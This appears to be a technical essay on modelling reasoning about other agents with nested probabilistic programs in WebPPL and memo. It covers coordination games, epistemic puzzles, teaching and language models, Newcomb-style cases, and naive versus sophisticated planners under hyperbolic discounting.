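In game theory, a set of choice probabilities that are softmax responses to one another is a **quantal response equilibrium**. The limit of 0.85 gives one, because if Bob goes to the popular bar 85% of the time, Alice's softmax response is to go there 85% of the time, and vice versa. It resembles a Nash equilibrium, except that the players are more likely to choose better actions instead of always choosing the best. The softmax program approaches this equilibrium from its base case, one level at a time.

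The game can have more than one equilibrium. If meeting is worth 5 instead of 2.2, Alice and Bob are in equilibrium when both go to the popular bar 99% of the time, and also when both go to the unpopular bar 99% of the time. The base case determines which equilibrium the recursion reaches. If `bob(0)` went to the popular bar less than about 47% of the time, the recursion would lead both of them to the unpopular one, even though each likes it slightly less.

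Stopping the nested inference at a finite depth corresponds to **level-k reasoning**. A level-0 player acts without thinking about anyone else, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on. A standard test is the beauty contest, in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player guesses 33 and a level-2 player guesses 22. Perfectly rational players who expected the same of everyone else would guess 0, but people's guesses usually reflect only a few levels of reasoning.

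Level-k players normally choose the best response instead of matching probabilities. In the meeting game, a level-1 player would always go to the popular bar, and so would players at higher levels. When one option is clearly better, people seem to behave more like this than like the program, which shifts towards the favoured option gradually with each level. In the Hi-Lo game, two players earn money only if they choose the same option, and one option pays more. More than 96% of players choose the better one. With an initial lean of 55%, Alice and Bob's program would need 15 levels to send 96% of players there. A stronger initial lean would require fewer levels, so the result doesn't refute the program, but it weakens the case for it as a description of how people behave.

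People's reasoning about others is limited in more ways than depth. In *Theory of mind and bounded rationality without interpretive overhead*, Shan and Kiselyov list beauty contests and coordination games among the uses of nested inference, and propose that the inner agent should often reason only approximately. In their example, a driver talks to a police officer who interprets the driver's words using a few random samples. A court would later check the words more carefully. Drivers who want to offer a bribe choose an ambiguous statement 30% of the time, compared with 21% for innocent drivers. The ambiguity helps because an officer may notice the offer while the court still has reasonable doubt.

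### When Bob wants to avoid Alice

In an exercise in the copy on Hugging Face, Bob wants to avoid Alice and she knows it. The programmer only has to change `===` to `!==` in Bob's condition. Alice's odds are still 11/9 times Bob's, but Bob's are now 11/9 divided by hers.

| Depth | Alice at the popular bar | Bob at the popular bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
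| 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The probabilities never converge, because whichever option Alice chooses, Bob has a reason to favor the other one, and Alice then has a reason to follow him.

If Alice doesn't know that Bob is avoiding her, her function should call the old version of `bob`, which models a Bob who wants to meet, and the real Bob's function should call hers. Her probability of choosing the popular bar then climbs as before. At depth 10 she goes there 98% of the time, Bob goes there 2% of the time, and they meet on about 4% of evenings. Deeper reasoning makes Alice less likely to meet Bob, because she wrongly assumes that he wants to meet her.

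The next exercise is to check whether random stopping would change the answer. Suppose each call to `bob` has a 10% chance of following his habit without further thought. The cycle then dies out, and Bob goes to the popular bar about 50% of the time and Alice about 55%. If they both want to meet, neither becomes certain to go there, because there is always some chance that the other has stopped thinking. Bob goes 88% of the time and Alice 90%.

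Tolpin and Dobkin find that stochastic conditioning can either settle or cycle, depending on how strongly the players feel. They measure this by how often each would choose the other's bar if they knew where the other was going:

| Aims | How often each would choose the other's bar | As depth grows |
|---|---|---|
| Bob chases, Alice avoids | Bob 75%, Alice 25% | settles |
| Bob chases, Alice avoids | Bob 90%, Alice 10% | keeps swinging between the bars |
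| Both avoid | 25% | settles close to the original habits |
| Both avoid | 5% | keeps swinging between the bars |

The difference follows from the softmax formula. Near an even split, a small change in one player's probability changes the other's by about m/2 times as much, where m is now the size of the reward or penalty for meeting. The change shrinks at each level if m is below 2, but if m is above 2, it grows at first, and the players end up swinging between the two bars by an amount that increases with m. The mild cases have m = 1.1, and the strong ones have m = 2.2 and 2.9.

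Tolpin and Dobkin suggest that such swings may show that rational behaviour is not always stable. A more cautious reading is that an equilibrium exists but the recursion fails to find it. Even when feelings are strong, there are probabilities near one half at which each player's behaviour is a softmax response to the other's. A fixed-point solver could find these probabilities, but adding levels of thought doesn't lead the players to them.

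### Taking turns

In the meeting game, the programmer has to choose a depth because neither player moves first. Tic-tac-toe provides its own base case, since the game ends when someone wins or the board is full. The central functions from the same chapter are:

```
var act = function(state, player) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var move = sample(movePrior(state));
    var eu = expectation(Infer(function() {
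      return utility(simulate(state, move, player), player);
    }));
    factor(eu);
    return move;
  });
};
var simulate = function(state, move, player) {
  var next = transition(state, move, player);
  if (isTerminal(next)) { return next; }
  else {
    var other = otherPlayer(player);
    return simulate(next, sample(act(next, other)), other);
  }
};
```

The function `movePrior` picks an empty square at random. A win is worth 10, a draw 0 and a loss −10. To evaluate a move, `act` plays it, then predicts the opponent's next move by running `act` for the opponent on a board with one fewer empty square. This nested call in turn simulates the first player's reply.

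Suppose x has just moved, and o must play on this board:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| x | x | |
| o | o | x |
| | | |

The chapter's first version of `act` has no `simulate`, so it evaluates the board straight after the move. Since o can't win immediately, all four empty squares get a utility of 0, and o blocks the top row only a quarter of the time. With `simulate`, leaving the top row open has a utility of about −10, because x will almost certainly complete it. Blocking has a utility of about 0, because good play then leads to a draw, so o blocks more than 99.9% of the time.

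As alpha grows, this becomes ordinary working backwards from the end of a game. Each player sees the board, so neither has to guess a simultaneous choice, and no cycle can arise. Chen and Chang (2019), in slides also titled *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning*, point out that the players and the rules are separate pieces of code. A programmer can therefore give one player a different style, such as a habit of misleading the other. They also note that the approach doesn't scale to a game like Go.

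### What the islanders know

Alice and Bob reason about each other's choices. In the puzzle of the blue-eyed islanders, people reason about what others know. The islanders don't know their own eye colour and may not discuss it. Anyone who works out their colour must announce it at noon the next day. A truthful visitor tells the whole tribe that at least one of them has blue eyes.

If there is only one blue-eyed islander, that person sees no other blue eyes and announces the next day. If there are two, each sees one other. When that person stays silent on the first day, each concludes that their own eyes must also be blue and announces on the second day. In general, m blue-eyed islanders all announce on day m.

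The following program covers an islander called Ana, who sees that another islander, Ben, has blue eyes:

```
var benKnows = function(anaIsBlue) {
  var belief = Infer(function() {
    var benIsBlue = flip(0.5);
    condition(benIsBlue || anaIsBlue);      // the visitor's announcement
    return benIsBlue;
  });
  return belief.score(true) > Math.log(0.99);
};

Infer(function() {
  var anaIsBlue = flip(0.5);
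  condition(benKnows(anaIsBlue) === false);  // Ben was silent on day 1
  return anaIsBlue;
});
```

If Ana's eyes were brown, Ben would have seen no blue eyes, inferred from the announcement that his own were blue, and spoken. The outer condition discards that run, so Ana is certain that her eyes are blue.

Ana and Ben could both already see blue eyes, so the visitor's announcement makes no difference in Ana's own query. It matters only in the query she runs for Ben. If the programmer deletes it there, Ben can't be certain of his own eye color whatever he sees, so Ana learns nothing from his silence and stays at 50%. The announcement has to appear at every level because it is common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. With three blue-eyed islanders, it makes a difference two queries down, when Ana imagines Ben imagining a third islander.

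Chen and Chang use the puzzle to show how easily a programmer can vary such a model. They add one line to let islanders sometimes raise a hand by accident, a change that would require reworking the standard logical argument. Suppose islanders raise a hand to announce that they know their eye colour, and those who don't know it do so by mistake 10% of the time. If Ben raised his hand on day 1 in the original puzzle, Ana would conclude that her eyes were brown. Now the probability that they are brown is 1 / 1.1 = 91%, because Ben may have raised his hand by mistake.

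### Teachers and speakers

People also choose actions in order to change what others believe. *Social cognition*, the WebPPL version of the chapter that introduced Sally, describes a game with two three-sided dice:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Die B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A teacher draws one of the dice and shows the learner one of its sides, and the learner has to guess which die it is. The teacher picks a side by conditioning on the learner guessing correctly. The learner picks a die by conditioning on the teacher having chosen that side. At depth 0, the learner assumes the teacher simply rolled the die.

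The teacher shows green. The depth-0 learner compares 0.3 for die B with 0.2 for die A and gives die B a probability of 60%. The depth-1 learner considers what a helpful teacher would have shown. With die B, the teacher would often show red, because red rules out die A, and would show green only 30% of the time. With die A, red would be useless, and the teacher would show green 41% of the time. The probability of die B is therefore 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.41) = 42%, so the learner now favors die A. The probability of die B falls to 36% at depth 2 and 34% at depth 3, and it approaches 31% at greater depths.

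*Social cognition* attributes this model to Shafto, Goodman and Frank's *Learning from others* (2012) and says that they describe tests of it in simple teaching games, but the experiments reviewed in that paper use other tasks. In one, adults read about a person who pressed two buttons on a box, after which a light came on. If the person knew how the box worked and wanted the light on, participants concluded that both buttons were necessary. If the person didn't know how it worked, participants were unsure. The model gives the same pattern. Its probability that both buttons are necessary is 1/3 if the person pressed buttons at random, 1/2 if the person wanted the light, and 2/3 after one step of reasoning about a teacher.

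The adults' experiment tests only whether people take goals into account. An experiment with children comes closer to the teaching game. An adult made a complicated toy squeak, either as a deliberate demonstration or apparently by accident. Children who saw the demonstration explored the toy less and discovered fewer of its other functions than children who saw the apparent accident. They seem to have reasoned that a teacher would have shown them anything else worth knowing. A follow-up found that children also explored less after teaching than after an adult made the toy squeak for their own purposes, so the result isn't explained by deliberate action alone. These findings support the direction of the model's predictions, but they don't show how many levels of reasoning people use or whether their beliefs match the predicted values. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths test a related model in which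 teachers choose examples of a concept. Human teachers chose much as the model predicts, and learners drew stronger conclusions when they knew that a teacher had picked the examples.

**Rational speech act** models apply the same recursion to language. Suppose that between 0 and 3 plants have sprouted, with each number equally likely, and a speaker can say that all, some or none have sprouted. Taken literally, "some" leaves a probability of 1/3 that all three have. But a speaker who had seen three sprouts would usually say "all", since it identifies the number exactly. A listener who reasons about such a speaker lowers the probability to 1/9. In the version on Hugging Face, the speaker is a softmax agent with alpha = 2 whose utility is the log of the probability that a literal listener gives the true number, and the probability that all three have sprouted falls to about 1/21. The listener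 thus tends to interpret "some" as "some but not all", even though its literal meaning includes "all". Shafto and colleagues report that a related model closely matched how adults used and understood words in ambiguous situations.

### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

Alice and Bob at least agree on the outcome they want. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent plays against an exact copy of itself:

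```
var player = function(depth) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var me = uniformDraw(['cooperate', 'defect']);
    var eu = (depth === 0) ? 0 : expectation(Infer(function() {
      var copy = sample(player(depth - 1));
      return payoff(me, copy);
    }));
    factor(alpha * eu);
    return me;
  });
};
```

If the copy cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, so the agent prefers it at every depth from 1 up. With alpha = 1, the probability of cooperating falls from 50% at depth 0 to 18% at depth 1, then rises to 23% at depth 2 and stays there. The 23% level is a quantal response equilibrium. With a large alpha, both players almost always defect and get 1 each.

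As in Newcomb's problem, running the same code twice doesn't make the agent's choice in one run affect the other. If the programmer stores one decision and lets both players read it, they either both cooperate or both defect. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 and mutual defection 1, so the agent cooperates 88% of the time with alpha = 1, and nearly always with a large alpha.

Adding `condition(me === copy)` to the inner query gives the same values of 3 and 1. Alice used the same line to look for Bob, but she made the mistake of treating her wish as if it had already come true. Here the line represents the agent's belief about how its copy will behave. A defector can object to it for the same reason as a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem.

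Choosing one policy for both copies can give yet another answer. If each copy cooperates with probability p, using its own random numbers, the average payoff is

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

This is highest at p = 1, so the agent cooperates. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 to 10, the average becomes 1 + 8p − 6p², and the best policy is to cooperate two-thirds of the time. Each copy then gets 3.67 on average, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, because the copies sometimes make different moves and one of them gets 10. Copies that read a single stored decision always make the same move, so they cooperate and get 3.

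## When conditioning on success changes what other agents do

Alice's program conditioned on meeting Bob, as if they had already met. This also changed where Bob was likely to go, but the program returned only Alice's bar, so that part of the error was hidden. A program that also returns the other person's location reveals the change.

### Zoe never meets Ali

Zoe wants to avoid Ali but doesn't know which bar he will choose. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum, in *Theories of Mind as Languages of Thought for Thought about Thought*, write her choice in the style of Sally's program. With two bars, and Ali at the first one 55% of the time, it becomes:

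```
var aliBar = function() { return flip(0.55) ? 'first' : 'second'; };

Infer(function() {
  var zoe = uniformDraw(['first', 'second']);
  var ali = aliBar();
  condition(zoe !== ali);
  return zoe === ali;
});
```

The last line computes whether they meet, and they never do. WebPPL tracks random choices but not who makes them, so the condition selects Ali's bar just as it selects Zoe's. *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this bug **perpetration confusion**, meaning confusion about which agent controls which choice. Levine's lucky transitions are the same mistake, except that the condition changes what the world does instead of what Ali does.

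The following original analysis measures how much of the query's output is wrong by comparing it with a forecast in which Zoe picks a bar by the same rule and Ali then goes wherever he was going anyway.

| Zoe | Ali | Conditioned query | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | first | 0 | 0.2475 |
| first | second | 0.45 | 0.2025 |
| second | first | 0.55 | 0.3025 |
| second | second | 0 | 0.2475 |

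Zoe and Ali actually meet on 49.5% of evenings. Zoe goes to the second bar 55% of the time in both columns. Her choice follows Sally's formula, with avoiding Ali as the success. Ali's own 55% is also the same in both columns. The query therefore gives the right probabilities for each person's choice of bar but the wrong probability that they meet.

Chandra and colleagues say the program gives the wrong answer even when it returns only Zoe's bar, and that the error is easiest to see in the chance of meeting. But the version they offer as correct gives exactly the same probabilities for Zoe's bar, so for this program the error appears only in the chance of meeting.

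They also say that the program gives Zoe "mind control" over Ali. With a uniform prior, "mind-reading" would be a better description, because the middle column shows what would happen if Zoe could see where Ali was and went to the other bar. "Mind control" fits once Zoe tends to go to one bar, because her habit then changes where Ali goes. If her prior puts her at the first bar 80% of the time, the condition favours runs in which Ali is at the second, and his probability of going to the first falls from 55% to 23%.

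### When the error reaches Zoe's own choice

A programmer who needs only Zoe's bar can therefore use the conditioned query safely. Problems arise when a later step reuses the runs that satisfied the condition.

Suppose Zoe can buy a disguise for 1, and being recognised by Ali would be as bad for her as losing 10. At the second bar she has a 45% chance of running into him, so the disguise prevents an average loss of 4.5 and she should buy it. If the program computes this decision inside the conditioned query, she never buys one, because Ali is never at the bar there.

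False beliefs can also carry over to the next day. In a longer version of the story, Zoe doesn't know where Ali works, but he is equally likely to work near either bar and goes to the nearer one 80% of the time. On Monday Zoe picks the second bar. Ali is at the first bar in every conditioned run, so before looking around, she is 80% sure that he works near there. If she avoids him on Tuesday by the same rule, she returns to the second bar 68% of the time. In reality, she finds him at the second bar on half of these Mondays and should then mostly try the first bar on Tuesday, but the program excludes the Mondays when they meet.

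Her first choice can go wrong as well if the programmer uses `factor`. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, have Zoe look for Ali instead, with a meeting worth 10:

```
factor(zoe === ali ? 10 : 0);
```

With the same two bars, this program predicts that Zoe and Ali meet more than 99.99% of the time and that Zoe chooses the first bar 55% of the time. But the bars' expected utilities are 5.5 and 4.5, so a softmax agent with alpha = 1 should choose the first bar 73% of the time and would meet Ali on 52% of evenings. The program gets both probabilities wrong because it exponentiates the payoff before averaging, as the flat program for Tom did.

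The remedy is also the same as Tom's. An inner query works out Zoe's chance of success at each bar, and the forecast draws Ali's bar afresh after she has chosen:

```
var zoeBar = Infer(function() {
  var mine = uniformDraw(['first', 'second']);
  var pAvoid = expectation(Infer(function() {
    return aliBar() !== mine ? 1 : 0;
  }));
  factor(Math.log(pAvoid));
  return mine;
});

Infer(function() {
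  return sample(zoeBar) === aliBar();    // true with probability 0.495
});
```

The Ali in the inner query is only Zoe's mental model of him. The Ali in the last query is the real one, and what Zoe wants cannot affect him.

Chandra and colleagues write that even experienced programmers often make this mistake. Their only support is a citation of Levine's tutorial, which analyses the problem in control and doesn't count programmers' errors. The distortion isn't always a mistake, since Solway and Botvinick treated a similar one as a prediction about people. A modeller might want Zoe to be a wishful thinker, but her wishes should still affect only her beliefs, not Ali.

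### Choices with owners

The language memo, short for "mental models", makes the programmer say whose choice each random draw is. Four statements do most of the work:

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| `Ali: chooses(b in Bars, wpp=...)` | Ali picks a bar with probability proportional to the weight after `wpp` |
| `Zoe: thinks[...]` | sets up Zoe's own model of events, which may be false |
| `Zoe: knows(Ali.b)` | gives Zoe the true value of Ali's choice |
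| `Zoe: observes Ali.b is Zoe.b` | updates Zoe's beliefs, here on finding Ali in her bar |

They correspond roughly to sampling, nested queries and conditioning in WebPPL, except that each belongs to an agent. Adapted from the published examples, with `share` as a function that returns 0.55 and 0.45, the correct program is:

```
Ali: chooses(b in Bars, wpp=share(b))
Zoe: thinks[
  Ali: chooses(b in Bars, wpp=share(b))
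]
Zoe: chooses(b in Bars, wpp=Pr[b != Ali.b])
return Pr[Zoe.b == Ali.b]
```

In Zoe's weight, `Ali.b` refers to the Ali she imagines, while in the last line it refers to the real one. If she were wrong about his habits, the two lines that begin with `Ali` would differ.

Now suppose the programmer forgets the probability and writes `wpp=(b != Ali.b)`. The compiler, which translates the program before it runs, stops with an error. Chandra and colleagues give a simplified form of the rule it applies. The statement `a: chooses(x in X, wpp=e)` is acceptable only if

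- the expression e is itself well formed;
- a has not already chosen x;
- a knows e.

Zoe doesn't know where Ali is, so she can't base a choice on it. She knows how likely she thinks each bar is, so `Pr[b != Ali.b]` passes. If the programmer adds `Zoe: knows(Ali.b)`, the version without the probability also passes and correctly predicts that they never meet.

Chandra, Nada Amin and Yizhou Zhang give the full rules in a formal model of memo. The rules imply that an agent who knows a value is certain of it, but an agent can also be certain of something false, so certainty doesn't imply knowledge. The earlier *Reasoning about “Reasoning about Reasoning”* (Zhang and Amin, 2022) gave a precise meaning to nested queries in a general language, including queries that call themselves. A general semantics of this sort also gives Zoe's faulty query a meaning and doesn't reject the program, because the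 program is valid as a statement about probabilities.

Chandra and colleagues note that such limits predate memo. The interactive POMDP, a 2005 framework for planning among other agents, already defined observations and transitions in a way that ruled out reading or controlling other minds. They say memo can express both that framework and simpler ones that take less computation.

### A theory of mind as a language

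Psychologists call a person's understanding of other minds a theory of mind. Chandra and colleagues propose that such a theory is a kind of programming language. A single program describes one situation, such as Zoe looking for Ali, but people can think about endless situations with any number of agents. A language can describe them all, and its content as a theory lies mainly in the programs it excludes. WebPPL is not a theory of mind in this sense because it allows programs in which Zoe is clairvoyant.

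Changing the language gives a different theory of mind. Without the requirement that a knows e, memo allows mind-reading, which may suit how children think of their parents or how believers think of a god. Removing `thinks` and `observes` leaves a smaller language that Chandra and colleagues call memo-junior and compare to a three-year-old's theory of mind. In a well-known test, a child learns that a sweet box contains a pencil and has to guess what a friend who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. Three-year-olds tend to say a pencil. The nearest program in memo-junior produces the same answer because it can only give the friend access to the true contents.

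Memo-junior can still represent what other people want, and young children do understand that an adult may prefer broccoli to crackers. The fit is reasonable, but Chandra and colleagues already knew which tests children fail when they chose what to remove. They also point out that `knows` appears 87 times in memo's 24 published example models and `thinks` 43 times, which they connect to evidence that children understand knowledge before belief. Those counts are weak evidence about children because they reflect what is convenient for cognitive scientists writing code. Chandra and colleagues call memo one candidate among many.

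### Shorter and faster programs

The PyPI page for *memo* reports programs at least three times shorter in some cases, and speedups of 3,000 times or more. *Building computational models of social cognition in memo*, by Chandra, Houlihan and Kleiman-Weiner, gives more typical figures. Programs often have four to five times fewer lines than handwritten implementations, and they usually run 100 to 1,000 times faster than earlier approaches.

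According to GitHub's *memo*, models run fast because the compiler lists every possible case and turns the whole model into array operations, which a graphics processor can run in parallel. This works only for choices with finitely many options, so a programmer has to divide a continuous quantity into small steps. For unbounded sets of hypotheses, or models that need a particular sampling method, the developers recommend other languages, including WebPPL.

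These numbers depend on what memo is compared with. memo's PyPI page doesn't specify which program or hardware the 3,000-fold figure refers to, and part of any such gain may come from the graphics processor. The page's one specific example is a planner for an agent that can't see the full state of the world. It takes 15 lines in memo and runs as fast as a hand-optimised version of 200 lines, so an expert can match memo's speed with much more code. Some of the larger claims also cover more than running time. In MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds*, Tenenbaum's "hundreds or thousands of times faster" includes the time people spend writing and debugging a model.

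### Who counts as the chooser?

The rule in memo depends on the programmer having labelled each choice correctly. *Discovering Agents* offers a test for such labels by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A mouse counts as an agent because it would take another route to the cheese if it knew the ice was more slippery. In memo, `chooses` can also describe a choice that would not change in this way. The published example represents Zoe's ignorance of Ali's job by having Ali choose a job at random, with equal weights that stay the same whatever the consequences.

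The rule also assumes that an agent is separate from everything it doesn't choose. *Embedded Agency* (2019) questions this with a character called Emmy, who is part of the environment she reasons about. Which action she takes is a fact about that environment, and it is unclear what it means for her to choose among actions when she will only take one. If other facts depend on the same things as her action, labeling the action as hers doesn't determine what she may infer from it.

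Newcomb's problem is such a case, so can a programmer write it in memo? I know of no published attempt. The following sketch is original and untested, and relies only on features that appear in the published examples:

```
agent: thinks[
  person: chooses(d in Acts, wpp=1),
  predictor: knows(person.d),
  predictor: chooses(p in Acts, wpp=(0.99 if p == person.d else 0.01))
]
agent: chooses(a in Acts, wpp=exp(alpha * E[payoff(a, predictor.p)]))
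```

This is encoding A in memo, with `person` as the agent's picture of someone like itself and d as that person's disposition. As written, the agent is causal and prefers two boxes, because its act `a` has no connection with d. To make the agent evidential, the programmer replaces the expectation with a conditional one:

```
E[payoff(a, predictor.p) * (person.d == a)] / Pr[person.d == a]
```

The agent now prefers one box. Both versions should satisfy the rule, since each weight depends only on the agent's own beliefs. The rule prevents the agent from using the actual prediction but does not settle whether the agent may treat its act as evidence about the prediction.

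A predictor that simulates the agent is harder to write the way one-boxers would like. The agent inside the predictor's `thinks` is separate from the real one, just as Zoe's imagined Ali is separate from Ali. This gives encoding B, so the agent usually takes both boxes. The programmer could instead write `predictor: knows(agent.a)`, but only after the line where the agent chooses. The program would then describe a predictor that fills the box after seeing the agent's choice, which two-boxers will say is a different problem.

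A two-boxer might say that the evidential agent also suffers from perpetration confusion, since it evaluates its act as if the act selected the prediction. I think the two cases differ. If every outcome were equally good, Zoe's bar and Ali's would be independent, because only Zoe's wish connected them, but the prediction would still match the person's disposition 99% of the time. The correlation with the prediction therefore doesn't come from what the agent wants. Whether the agent should act on that correlation is the old dispute between EDT and CDT, and a two-boxer can still say no.

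## Planning over time as inference about one's future selves

An agent that makes several choices in a row also has to predict its own later choices. For example, whether someone should walk home past a donut shop depends on what they will do when they get to the door. The program represents the later self as a nested query, much like the opponent in tic-tac-toe.

### Two functions that call each other

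Evans and colleagues write the sequential agent as a pair of functions. Lightly adapted, they are:

```
var agent = function(state, delay) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var choice = uniformDraw(actions);
    factor(alpha * expUtility(state, choice, delay));
    return choice;
  });
};
var expUtility = function(state, action, delay) {
  var later = function() {
    var next = transition(state, action);
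    var nextAction = sample(agent(next, delay + 1));
    return expUtility(next, nextAction, delay + 1);
  };
  var now = utility(state, action) / (1 + k * delay);
  return isFinal(state) ? 0 : now + expectation(Infer(later));
};
```

The first function is the familiar softmax agent. The second adds the utility of acting now to the expected utility of everything that follows. To find out what follows, it moves to the next state, samples the agent's own next action there, and evaluates that action in the same way. If k is 0, `delay` has no effect and the value of action a in state s is

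EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there.

The value of an action therefore depends on what the agent expects to do later. In an example from the textbook that StampyAI reprints, an agent starts at 0 on a number line, can move one step at a time, and gets a utility of 1 if it reaches 3 by its fourth and last turn. The first step to the right is worth almost exactly 1, because the agent expects to keep moving right. If it expected its later selves to choose at random among left, right and staying put, the same step would be worth 1/9.

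### Preferences that reverse as a reward comes closer

The variable `delay` counts the steps between the present and the moment of a reward, and the code divides the reward by 1 + k × delay. This is hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human impatience. With k = 1, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 100 / 31 = 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 110 / 32 = 3.44, so the agent prefers to wait the extra day for the $110. The two options are equal when the $100 is nine days away, and the agent switches to preferring the $100 when it is closer than that.

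Exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by the same fraction for each day of delay, doesn't cause such reversals because the ratio between the two discounted sums stays the same. With a fraction of 0.95, the sums are worth about $21 and $22 from a month away, and $100 and $104.50 on the thirtieth day. The textbook cites a 1955 proof by Strotz that every smooth discount function other than the exponential leads to reversals.

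### One argument separates two planners

An agent whose preferences will change can either foresee the change or fail to. The code above fails to. It predicts the next action with `agent(next, delay + 1)`, a self that still looks at rewards from today's distance. When tomorrow comes, however, the program will choose by calling `agent(next, 0)`. Economists call this planner naive. The sophisticated planner differs in one argument:

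```
var nextAction = sample(agent(next, 0));
```

The line after it still uses `delay + 1`, because the present self still judges outcomes by their delay from the present and has changed only its prediction of what it will do.

Bushong (2025), in *Behavioral Economics*, tells students to solve for the sophisticated planner by treating each day's self as a separate player in a game and working backwards from the last day. The solution never includes a plan that a later self would reject. The naive planner chooses the plan that best fits its present preferences, takes the first step, and then makes a new plan.

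### Ten days to do the work

In the textbook's procrastination problem, an agent has a task with a deadline. Doing the work lowers the agent's utility by 1 that day. The reward arrives the next day and shrinks by 0.1 for each day the agent has waited. With a ten-day deadline, the agent can work on any of the first nine days, and the tenth is only for collecting the reward.

Suppose the full reward is 4.5, k is 2 and alpha is very large, so the agent always takes the option it values most. On day 1, working is worth −1 + 4.5 / 3 = 0.50. Working on day 2 is worth −1/3 + 4.4 / 5 = 0.55 as judged on day 1, because the delay discounts the cost by two-thirds.

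| Day | Work today | Wait, as the naive planner sees it | Wait, as the sophisticated planner sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |

The naive planner always intends to work tomorrow, so it waits eight times and works on day 9, the last possible day. The sophisticated planner reasons backward from day 9, when it knows it would work. It also knows it would wait on days 7 and 8, so waiting on day 6 would mean a delay of three days. That is worth less than working at once, so it would work on day 6. By the same reasoning, it would also work on days 4 and 2. On day 1 it waits, correctly expecting to work the next day.

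Without discounting, the agent would work on day 1 and end up with 3.5. The sophisticated planner gets 3.4 and the naive one 2.7. With a reward of 2.5, neither discounting planner ever does the work, but on each of the first eight days the naive one intends to do it.

In a 1999 paper cited in the lecture slides *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), O'Donoghue and Rabin define procrastination as waiting when a time-consistent person with the same long-run preferences would act. If the undiscounted agent is taken as that person, both planners procrastinate here. O'Donoghue and Rabin call the opposite mistake, acting when the time-consistent person would wait, "preproperation".

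Foresight can cause that second mistake. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth 9 today, 16 tomorrow and 30 the day after (invented numbers), with k = 1. The naive planner waits today, because 30 / 3 = 10 is more than 9, and then drinks the wine tomorrow, because 16 is more than 30 / 2 = 15. The sophisticated planner foresees that it would drink the wine tomorrow, so it values waiting at only 16 / 2 = 8. It drinks the wine today and gets 9, while the naive planner gets 16.

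### A walk past the donut shop

The two planners also differ in the routes they take. In the textbook's example, Bob walks through a grid of streets to find dinner at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop, or one of two identical branches of a donut chain. Each restaurant gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a meal can taste good but feel bad afterwards.

The textbook leaves readers to find numbers that produce both routes. In one set that works, donuts have a utility of +10 and then −10, the café has −10 and then +20, k = 1, and the penalty for walking is negligible. The direct route to the café passes the northern donut shop.

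| Destination | Value at the start | Value beside Donut North |
|---|---|---|
| Café, direct route | 0.97 | 1.50 |
| Café, long way round | 0.82 | – |
| Donut South | 0.33 | – |
| Donut North | 0.24 | 1.67 |

A naive Bob sets out for the café by the direct route, reaches Donut North, and goes in. If he had wanted donuts all along, he would have gone to Donut South, which is closer to where he started. A sophisticated Bob foresees that he would give in at Donut North, so he takes the long way round to the café. If that road were closed, he would go straight to Donut South, because the direct route would lead him into Donut North, which takes one step longer to reach.

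A time-consistent agent without noise would take neither route, whatever food it preferred. So an observer who sees Bob take one of them learns something about how he plans as well as about his tastes.

### Inferring what a biased planner wants

Evans and colleagues built an observer that infers both at once. Its hypotheses are complete agents, each defined by five things:

- the agent's beliefs about which restaurants are open;
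- its utilities;
- its type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated);
- its discount strength k;
- its noise parameter alpha.

The observer starts with independent uniform priors over limited ranges and weights each possible agent by the probability that it would have made the observed choices. To calculate this, the program divides the continuous quantities into a grid and enumerates the cases.

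From the naive walk, the model infers that Bob is either very noisy or naive. If he is naive, he must prefer the café to donuts, because he set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts on the way. From the sophisticated walk, the model infers that the café's utility and the discount strength are in balance, since someone who liked the café enough could have walked past the donuts without giving in. If the noodle shop is closed and Bob may not know it, another possible explanation is that he went that way for noodles.

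In a third case, Bob takes three walks. He eats donuts on two of them and goes to the café on the other, by the long route. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café. In a model without time inconsistency, the inferred preference is for donuts, and only noise can explain the café visit.

Three experiments compared these inferences with people's.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Result |
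|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | rate four explanations of a walk, after two earlier walks that suggest a liking for the café | giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, scored highest |
| 2 | 31 (naive walk), 40 (sophisticated walk) | explain a walk in their own words, with no background | false beliefs and plain preferences were more common than temptation; people and model had the same top three |
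| 3 | 50 | decide which restaurant Bob prefers after three walks | 54% chose the café |

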